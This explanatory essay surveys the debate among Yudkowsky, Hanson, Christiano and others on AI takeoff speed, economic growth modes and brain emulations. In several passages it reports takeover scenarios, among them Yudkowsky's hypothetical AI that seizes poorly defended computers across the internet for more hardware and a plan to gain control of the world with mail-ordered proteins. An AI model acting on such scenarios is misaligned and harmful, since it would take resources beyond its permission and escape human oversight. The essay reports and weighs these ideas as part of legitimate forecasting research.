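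*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* collects mixed evidence on whether these returns might be limited. When a chess program gets exponentially more computing power, its rating rises only linearly, which suggests diminishing returns. Better algorithms helped more. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 using 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 using 2.4 billion. Intel had to spend exponentially more on research to keep improving its chips, but their computing power grew faster than the spending. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

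Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covered all of these cases. He wanted each side to write down how returns depend on computing power, algorithms and effort, and then to say which versions historical evidence had already ruled out. His own case that returns are large was informal. He based much of it on human evolution, in which he saw no sign that better brains had become exponentially harder to produce.

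He also admitted that he couldn't say when an intelligence explosion would occur or what the minimum conditions for starting one were, and that he knew relatively little about how intelligence grows with extra hardware. In 2008 he had written of weeks or hours, but he now thought the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be anywhere from seconds to years. That range includes much of what others would call a slow takeoff.

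### A year every 31 seconds

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every 18 months, was the usual basis for forecasts of AI. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed the same trend continuing after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain, since minds like that would surely design chips faster than people do. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the ability of the minds improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match.

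He compared the problem to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky thought Moore's law was also a record of what happened under particular conditions, in which the engineers had human brains.

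He then took the extreme case of a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours. He argued that physics should allow at least that speed, because neurons fire only about 2 to 200 times a second and their signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds and get through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in roughly 21 hours. He asked whether engineers who could do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds would still need 18 months of our time to produce the next generation of chips.

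In a less extreme version, the researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so the total approaches 36 months, when speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky called this calculation naive and trusted only its direction, that Moore's law should speed up if faster engineers design the chips.

Tim Tyler, a blog reader, objected that chip engineers already use computers, so the loop already exists. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a test of how strong it is. He asked how much Intel's next generation of chips would be delayed if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much progress would speed up if they had sealed computers from 2018. He said he couldn't answer because he didn't work at Intel.

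Yudkowsky didn't expect Moore's law to matter much during the takeoff itself, because an AI would have faster ways to improve than waiting for new chips. An investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour, with the returns reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. That is much better than an investment that pays back a hundredfold after a year, as long as the hourly gains continue.

### Why the gains would stay in one place

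A fast takeoff could still happen everywhere at once, but Yudkowsky doubted it would and gave his reasons in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", the last of the five posts. He expected that an AI able to replace a human in biology research would need a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. He thought an economy of AIs that each had human-like skill in only one field was as unlikely as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

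Yudkowsky also expected these general AIs to find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that ran the same code and each saw an apple for the first time would still store their ideas about it in what amounted to different languages. Programmers in 2008 could buy data for a new AI, but they couldn't buy what another program had learned and add it to their own. Changes to an AI's code would be just as hard to sell, because a change that helped one design would be of little use in another. Yudkowsky accepted that some general algorithms would be worth selling. But he thought AIs that could understand and install them could already do AI theory, and he expected a takeoff to have begun by then.

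If improvements stay with the project that makes them, so do the further gains that build on them. A head start therefore matters more as growth speeds up. A one-month lead means about 0.3 percent more output when output doubles every 20 years, while a four-week lead means 16 times the ability when ability doubles every week.

The leader might also gain much more hardware at once. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a large number legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new machines, so it might lead to more improvements, much as adding uranium raises the *k* of a pile.

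Even if many AIs shared their discoveries, people would be left out, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. An AI that thought at anything like computer speed would also have little reason to explain an idea to someone who would take the equivalent of a year, at the AI's speed, to grasp it and would then probably give a wrong answer.

The argument about trade relied heavily on the state of AI in 2008, when every project had its own design. Yudkowsky said it would hold only if that didn't change drastically. It has changed, since most large language models now share a basic architecture, and developers can download some of them and train them further. Rivals can also copy an idea without copying any code, which was one of Hanson's objections.

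### Diminishing returns

The simplest objection to the argument is that easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky replied in *Hard Takeoff* that people who said this were inventing a convenient curve. He asked why the easy gains should end at about human level rather than far above it, and why returns should diminish at just the rate that gives a gentle takeoff. He did concede one possible exception, which was that blind evolution might have had rising returns while intelligent designers faced falling ones.

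This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress will stop exactly at human level, but returns can also fall steadily at every level. The 2013 LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* points out that the only equation Yudkowsky gave describes ordinary exponential growth. Rabbit populations and bank balances also grow exponentially, but slowly enough for people to manage. The speed of growth depends on *m*, which Yudkowsky never estimated.

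The gap between stalling and exploding can also be wider than a keyhole. Suppose ability, *y*, grows at a rate proportional to *yᵃ*, where *a* measures how strongly ability feeds back into growth. If *a* is greater than one, ability becomes infinite in finite time, and if *a* equals one, growth is exponential. If *a* is between zero and one, ability keeps rising forever without exploding. When *a* is one half, for example, ability eventually rises with the square of time. Whether people would have time to react still depends on the starting speed, which the equation doesn't supply.

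A commenter asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff if he couldn't calculate its path. Yudkowsky replied that you can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth, even if you don't know exactly where it will go. Similarly, speeds that people can follow are a small part of all possible speeds, so he expected an AI to be either much slower or much faster. The commenter replied that AI would start at human speed rather than a random one, because people would be building it and supplying its hardware.

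In 2013 Yudkowsky allowed for AIs that improve slowly and steadily by themselves. He thought there might be few of them, and that any such AI would be moving towards an intelligence explosion.

### Experiments and hardware

Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as cell division. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 15 months of thinking and three months of waiting for factories and tests. Thinking a million times faster would cut the total from 18 months to about three, a sixfold gain, and any further gain would have to come from less waiting.

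Yudkowsky's main answer was that an AI would choose work that involves little waiting, such as rewriting its code or renting computers. He also suspected that people don't learn all they could from the data they already have, in which case a better mind would need fewer new experiments. But he acknowledged that instruments for sensing and moving things tend to improve more slowly than computers.

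The protein plan is the hardest part to believe. Hanson doubted in 2008 that an AI could gain control of the world with a handful of proteins ordered by post. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Their existence shows that such machinery is possible, but a mind might still need a long series of failed laboratory attempts to design a new kind.

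Another possibility is that the first capable AI will already be using so much of the world's computing power that it can't easily get more. Yudkowsky didn't find this implausible and said he was generally uncertain about it. But he pointed out that an AI needing that much hardware probably has poor algorithms, and so has more to gain from improving them.

### Are brains already close to the limit?

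In a 2008 comment, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. He reasoned that evolution hadn't been all that clever in designing the brain. If he was right, an AI that started in a large data centre would have enormous room to improve without new hardware.

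Yudkowsky later used energy limits to estimate how much faster than a brain a machine could run. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules or so. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. It has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumed that each is active about once a second. That is enough energy for some 70 million erasures every time a synapse is active. A brain-like machine could therefore run a million times faster on the same power and still have enough energy for about 70 erasures per synapse activation.

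In 2023 the LessWrong writer Jacob Cannell argued that this was the wrong comparison, and that the brain is already near the physical limits of efficiency. A synapse does something more like multiplying two quantities than flipping a switch, and multiplying takes far more energy than erasing one bit. Reliable operations also use much more energy than the theoretical minimum, and both brains and chips use a lot of energy to move signals. Cannell concluded that an AI couldn't make the huge gains in efficiency that a foom would require.

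Yudkowsky had accepted in 2008 that physical limits exist, but said they wouldn't affect his prediction if they were very high compared with human brains. Cannell denies that they are that high. Yudkowsky's 2013 calculation contains the beginning of an answer. After each impulse, a neuron has to pump many ions back across its membrane, which light in an optical fibre doesn't require.

If Cannell is right, the desktop guess is very doubtful, but minds far faster than ours are still possible. A mind as efficient as the brain would need 20 megawatts instead of 20 watts to think a million times faster, and a large data centre can supply that. The energy argument also doesn't show that the brain uses its operations well. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which Yudkowsky considered a fair criticism of the brain's design. Cannell thinks the brain's ways of learning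 are good too, but thermodynamics can't show whether he is right. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than better hardware.

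## Why did Hanson expect the whole economy to accelerate?

Hanson based his forecast on estimates of world output over two million years, whereas Yudkowsky based his on how a mind might improve itself. Hanson concluded from these estimates that growth had sped up abruptly at least twice, and that if it did so again, world output might double in weeks. He expected a change almost as startling as Yudkowsky's foom, but shared by firms and workers around the world.

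### Three eras of growth

Hanson set out his model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998; revised 2000). He needed figures for world output from long before anyone kept accounts. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated these from population, which is a rough measure of output because most people in history lived close to subsistence. Hanson kept De Long's figures back to 10,000 BC. He discarded the earlier ones, which came from one author's forty-year-old speculation, and used newer estimates of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

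He then looked for a few exponential curves that would match the series when combined. Each curve represents a growth mode, a long era with one typical doubling time. In the simplest version he added the curves together, so a slow mode that starts large makes up nearly all of the total until a faster mode that starts tiny overtakes it. Four curves fitted well, with an average error of 1.8 percent. But one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the start of the industrial era.

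Hanson preferred a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* into total output *C*:

*C* = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, *C* is the plain sum of the modes. When *a* is very large, *C* is whichever mode is larger, so growth switches speed at once. When *a* is close to zero, the switch is extremely slow. Hanson's best fit had *a* = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He found this difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming released workers for industry and industry improved farming. Three modes were now enough, and the average error was 1.7 percent.

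The table compares this fit with the rounder figures he gave ten years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Mode | Doubling time, paper | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 900 years | About 250 times in both |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 15 years | About 145 times in the paper, 60 in the article |

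The two columns give different doubling times for industry. The world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but he expected a doubling time of 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over from the farming mode, a slow transition whose midpoint he put in 2020.

Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not start earlier was that a new growth mode needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. A faster process can also exist inside the old economy for a long time without much effect on the total. In 1750, for example, world output took around a century to double, but the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. Hanson took this as weak evidence that the industrial era grew out of networks of specialists sharing what they knew. Most fast-growing activities slow down when the size of the whole economy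 limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match.

### From years to weeks

Hanson asked what would happen if another mode arrived and the jump resembled the earlier ones. With the figures from his 2008 article, the sums are short:

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. One that doubles every three weeks grows more than 100,000-fold.

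Hanson's own range in the article was shorter, from a week to a month. He may have started from the 6.3-year figure, which gives nine days to about five and a half weeks. His paper had forecast 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years". On Overcoming Bias, he complained that the magazine's opening was too bold because it presented him as expecting a new discontinuity, when he had written in his last draft only that one "may" come.

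Hanson thought that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible change. It might then grow a million-fold over the next two years.

Hanson had less evidence for when the next jump would come. World output doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven in the farming era, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times in the industrial era, so by that standard the next jump was overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings, the jump will come around 2075. Hanson also tested his models on data that stopped at 1900. The model that summed four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial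 transition 40 years later than it did when fitted to the full data. He concluded that such models were less reliable about timing than about growth rates. One Overcoming Bias commenter complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, since most people who had heard it would be dead if growth took off in 2130.

The forecast of a few weeks also depends heavily on the choice of formula. A sum of four curves fits almost as well as the formula Hanson prefers and has the same number of adjustable parameters, but it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. If the next jump resembles one of those, the economy's new doubling time would be either one year or four years. So two formulas that fit the same 54 data points almost equally well allow doubling times anywhere from nine days to four years.

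### Workers who can be copied

Hanson thought an invention could cause such a jump only if it affected much of the economy. Improving one part of a large system brings diminishing gains to the whole, and in rich countries farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of the economy. Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of American output, so he thought even machines that build things molecule by molecule would do little more than make capital goods cheaper. But wages made up about two thirds of all income, and a replacement for human labour would affect every industry at once.

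For the same reason, he doubted that a single machine could make a series of innovations in a week and take over the world. In his view, most progress consists of small improvements by the people who build and use things. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so he expected its total output to grow more smoothly than any one technology. He thought only a few innovations in history had been big enough to noticeably change its growth rate.

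Hanson thought the next acceleration might come from brain emulations. He guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. Factories could then mass-produce skilled labour, which has always been scarce.

Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth, and Hanson compared tasks to land along a coastline to explain why emulations would be different. The tasks that people do best are on high ground, machines do the tasks under water, and the water rises as machines improve. Each rise takes some jobs but makes the remaining human work more valuable. Cars, for instance, put stable hands out of work but raised the pay of machinists and designers. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks, so the water would reach the edge of a wide plateau, and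 a small further rise would flood nearly all of it.

Growth would speed up partly because copying an emulation takes far less time than raising and educating a child. Hanson thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. Computing costs also fall much faster than the economy grows, and once most workers are computers, labor costs would fall with them. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers. None of this requires emulations to be smarter than the people they copy or to redesign themselves, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast depended on machines that do both.

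Hanson also modelled the effect of machine intelligence on growth in a separate paper. According to a passage quoted by the same commenter, growth would rise from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. This tenfold jump is much smaller than the 60-fold or 250-fold jumps he took from history. Hanson noted in his paper on growth modes that such models could also give doubling times much shorter than a year, but the step from 18 months to a few weeks is based mainly on the historical pattern.

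Wages would fall to the cost of making and running another emulation, because whenever workers earned more than that, someone would make more copies. Emulations would then live at subsistence, and most humans could no longer support themselves by working. A few might still work for customers who wanted to be served by a human. People who owned land, or businesses that built and supplied the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson thought a small part of this wealth would be enough to keep everyone comfortable, but people who owned nothing would benefit only if the owners chose to support them.

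He described this society in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). Most of its emulations are copies of a few hundred very productive people. They typically think about a thousand times as fast as humans and live in a few extremely dense cities. The economy doubles every month or so, and the era may last only a year or two of calendar time. Hanson had already suggested in his 2008 article that emulations might have bodies a few millimetres tall, with billions living in the space of one skyscraper.

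Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *The Age of Em* (2016) that Hanson took for granted that emulations are as human as anyone else, and wrote very little about the lives of biological people. Hanson answered that these were complaints about language and emphasis. The growth forecast doesn't depend on who is right, because an emulation that did the work without any inner life would raise output just as much.

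The economist Charles Jones (2026) raises a more serious difficulty in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he argues that "weak links" will hold growth back. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. This is a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from AI that does only part of each job. It is weaker against emulations, which could also choose the matrix. But emulations would still have to wait for power stations and factories to be built, and an economy can't keep doubling every three weeks unless its equipment grows nearly as fast.

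### How much can two jumps show?

The obvious weakness in Hanson's extrapolation is that it rests on only two jumps between economies, or three if we count the change from growing brains to growing populations. He knew this, and wrote in 2008 that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". That is a fair reason to take another jump seriously, but two past cases are too few to establish how large it would be.

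The ancient data are also poor. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, described population figures for most of the world as guesses even between 1500 and 1800, in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (Garfinkel, 2020). He recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, Hanson himself has complained about the figures from before 10,000 BC, but AI Impacts found that its own conclusions didn't seem sensitive to them.

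Christiano, who took part in the same discussion, used an example to show how much can depend on one number. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have grown 13,000-fold by the year 0, which is far too much. In that case, growth must have sped up during the farming era, and Hanson was wrong to give that era a single doubling time. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low by half, the same calculation gives only about 100-fold growth, which Christiano found much more plausible.

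Garfinkel tested for acceleration by checking whether population grew faster when it was larger, and found no significant sign that it did in data up to 1700. That fits Hanson's picture of steady growth between jumps, but Garfinkel gave the result little weight because the data were so bad. He guessed that foragers, farmers and industrial societies had grown for quite different reasons, and that growth within each era was probably irregular rather than steady, with a rough upper limit. If he is right, history is evidence that such limits can be lifted, but it can't be used to estimate a doubling time for the next era.

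### One accelerating curve

Another way to read the same history is as a single curve that keeps getting steeper. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explored this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Leaving out the random shocks he added, his equation is

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. As in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the computers they improve, the total time is finite,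 and output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047.

The acceleration comes from ideas, which everyone can use at once. Roodman starts with an economy that has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, because it amounts to adding a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well makes the other three twice as productive, so output rises to four units. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple all four inputs, and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard growth models don't produce this acceleration because in them technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on it.

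Roodman took the infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might shoot up or collapse, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output in the model collapsed instead of exploding. He also cited an earlier example of why such curves shouldn't be taken literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote.

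Hanson had already considered such a curve in his paper. His best version reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his growth modes. This answer was reasonable but not decisive, because his models have eight adjustable parameters and a simple accelerating curve has only two or three. Christiano argued in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that a model with more parameters should start with lower odds, since any particular set of values is less likely to be right. Roodman added there that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in the field, hadn't specified how random shocks affect growth, so there was no rigorous way to compare the fits.

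Roodman's own tests produced evidence for Hanson's view. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the data in between. He accepted that growth may well speed up in episodes.

Hanson's and Roodman's models both predicted faster growth than the world has had lately. All four of Roodman's data points since 1990 fall low in his model's predicted range. Hanson's preferred formula implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years in 2020, the midpoint of the industrial transition. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

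Both readings allow much faster growth, and Roodman pointed out that a series of ever-larger jumps of the kind Hanson described would also end in a singularity. The readings differ more in how growth would speed up. If each doubling takes a third less time than the last, starting from 19 years, the economy passes through a four-year doubling well before a one-year doubling, as in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. A jump between growth modes could give much less warning.

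### What Hanson expects now

Hanson still expects another jump, but he has become vaguer about when. In 1998 he thought it might well come within a century. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away. By 2023 he was writing that, if past trends continued, the transition would probably begin "sometime in the next few centuries" (quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*). He thought the transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster.

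Hanson has also considered language models as an alternative to emulations. When GPT-3 was making news, he guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that emulations were "a bit more likely" to reach human level first. In more recent posts, he usually mentions AI and emulations together and treats them as having much the same effect on growth, since owners could copy either kind of worker.

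Hanson now worries mainly that growth will stop. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that falling birth rates will soon shrink the world's population and that innovation will then halt. He estimates that the remaining progress will equal a bit over 50 years' worth at past rates. Human-level AI or emulations might arrive before innovation stops and replace the missing workers. If they do, he still expects the economy to double every few months or faster, and the wages of digital minds to fall quickly to subsistence unless regulation prevents it. He said in an Overcoming Bias comment thread that he was making no claim about when either technology would arrive, and that AI mostly brings forward changes that were coming anyway.

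Hanson is somewhat hopeful about the result. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people may let market competition shape AIs more freely than human life, and that this could keep AI cultures adapting. He fears that laws forcing AI to stay aligned with human culture would prevent this, whereas Yudkowsky considers such alignment necessary for survival.

Hanson's paper described the early stage of a new growth mode as a small, fast-growing economy inside a large, slow one, and the American AI economy resembles this in one recent measurement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports that economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada found it growing by about 2,000 percent a year, which means doubling in less than three months, yet largely invisible in GDP. If a sector that made up 1 percent of the economy kept doubling every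 three months, it would be as large as everything else combined in under two years. But Hanson also warned in his paper that such processes almost always slow down as they approach the limits set by the rest of the economy.

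## What is slow takeoff, and why did Christiano expect it?

Like Hanson, Christiano expected AI to speed up the whole economy, but he reasoned from how people develop technology rather than from past eras of growth. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people nearly always work out how to make a slightly worse version of a thing before they make the thing itself. If that holds for AI, the world economy will already be growing extraordinarily fast when superintelligence arrives.

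Christiano defined slow takeoff as a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, which can be checked against output figures. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts generalized the test to any period, so that whenever output doubles in *n* years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
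|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the current pace) | 2.8 percent |
| 8 years | 9 percent |
| 4 years | 19 percent |
| 2 years | 41 percent |
| 1 year | 100 percent |

Suppose output grows by 10, 15, 22 and 33 percent in four successive years. It has then slightly more than doubled (1.10 × 1.15 × 1.22 × 1.33 ≈ 2.05), so a one-year doubling after that would count as a slow takeoff. If growth is instead 3, 5, 10 and 40 percent, output rises by only 67 percent over the four years, so a doubling in the fifth year would count as a fast takeoff. People would surely notice 40 percent growth, so even a fast takeoff by this definition could come with some warning.

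### Why the name misleads

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI will change the world more before superintelligence exists, though the term suggests that AI will take longer to matter. He described the fast view as one in which weaker systems have modest effects, and then annual growth jumps from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent in between.

Yudkowsky thought this description unfair. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the log of a September 2021 chat in which he commented on the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so their forecast puts AI's large effects further from 2021. He also never expected 3,000 percent growth, and his main forecast was that the economy would keep growing by about 5 percent a year until everyone dropped dead within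 the same three seconds.

The LessWrong user Raemon objected to the term "slow takeoff" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. In a gradual takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so superintelligence might well arrive sooner than if nobody applied AI to AI research until late in the process. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the post reviews, expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

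Even smooth progress can fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI starts at 1 percent of output and the rest grows by 3 percent a year. If the AI part doubles every year, total output more than doubles between the third year and the seventh, when it is growing by only 37 percent a year, so the takeoff is slow. If the AI part doubles every three months, total output grows by 18 percent in the first year and triples in the second, so the takeoff is fast even though AI grew at a constant rate throughout.

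### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a valuable system is easier to build, so if many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first. The second is that an AI slightly short of superintelligence would be almost as useful as a superintelligent one, so it would produce almost as much economic growth and military power.

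Christiano expected slow takeoff because investors compete for profit. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier an investor could have spent half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. A large gap in capability between one system and the next could remain only if every investor overlooked it.

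Yudkowsky granted that one can always find a precursor by looking hard enough, but he denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical and produced next to no power.

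Christiano answered a week later that these were innovations, which start small and grow into industries before they matter much. He, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra went through the cases in a second set of chats. The Wright Flyer had to become far better before it was important, and by then many people were working on aircraft. Christiano had already dismissed Bitcoin as small even beside the AI industry of 2021.

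Christiano found nuclear weapons harder to explain and called them "the outer limit of what looks plausible". But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. He estimated that it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more dollars for the bomb to significantly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky thought that this kind of accounting could make anything look like business as usual.

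Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about Go more than any other AI example. Christiano first estimated that programs had improved by about one stone, a unit of handicap, each year since 1980, and that DeepMind's AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that stones understated the jump. Christiano then recalculated in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the old rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but DeepMind achieved it in five. After some adjustments, Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of the trend, and agreed that this was much more than his first estimate.

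His explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before, so a large laboratory could easily outdo programmers working alone. He expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it became dangerous, which would leave few easy gains. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky thought that Christiano was assuming a world without secrets, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of valuable facts that hardly anyone has noticed. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial route to powerful AI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky objected that investors that alert would also have had vaccine factories ready before Covid. He expected the decisive system to be a strange prototype, somewhat outside the area getting most of the investment. This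 is probably the clearest statement of what divides the two men, who disagree about how well companies spot opportunities as much as about the nature of intelligence.

### Mediocre self-improvement before great

Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In the 2021 chat he imagined AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive, after allowing for every delay. The next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, they will all fit within twelve months, so even a slow takeoff could be fast by ordinary standards.

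Christiano argued that if AI's speed at improving AI rises smoothly, AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He expected the next doubling of its ability to take around a year at that point, and questioned why AI would overtake researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't behave like this, and again cited the sharp threshold in the nuclear pile. He added that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant by the standards of evolution. He thought the mediocre stage for AI might last a month, or an hour.

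He wouldn't accept Christiano's premise that the field has a measurable speed. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. Christiano suggested the falling amount of computing power needed for a fixed task, and Yudkowsky said that would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant. (AI companies now try to measure how much their models speed up their own research.)

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander suggested thinking of research as a joint product of human and AI labor. As AI gets better, the human time needed for each discovery will fall to a few seconds before it falls to zero. If AI does half of the steps instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent of the steps it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Large gains therefore come well before full automation, which supports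 Christiano's view. But going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the speed by ten, and the arithmetic doesn't show how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

Yudkowsky could argue that any AI able to do two thirds of the work could do all of it. Alexander doubted this, since in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some of the problems.

### From chimpanzees to humans

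Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase had no dramatic results, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky concluded that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but much less than 10 percent of its effect on the world.

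Alexander tried scaling this to AI, though he called the comparison very forced. Seven million years is about 1.4 percent of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, when complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history, counted from the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, is about one year. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee couldn't double the world economy, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff.

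Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on any talent for science or for building up knowledge over generations. Evolution also doesn't plan for future benefits, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching others' children. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things may have been available but not selected for. Once circumstances changed, selection for such skills could start quite suddenly. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems all along and will take any easy improvement they find. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales soar overnight when it finally opens one, but only because of a very odd oversight.

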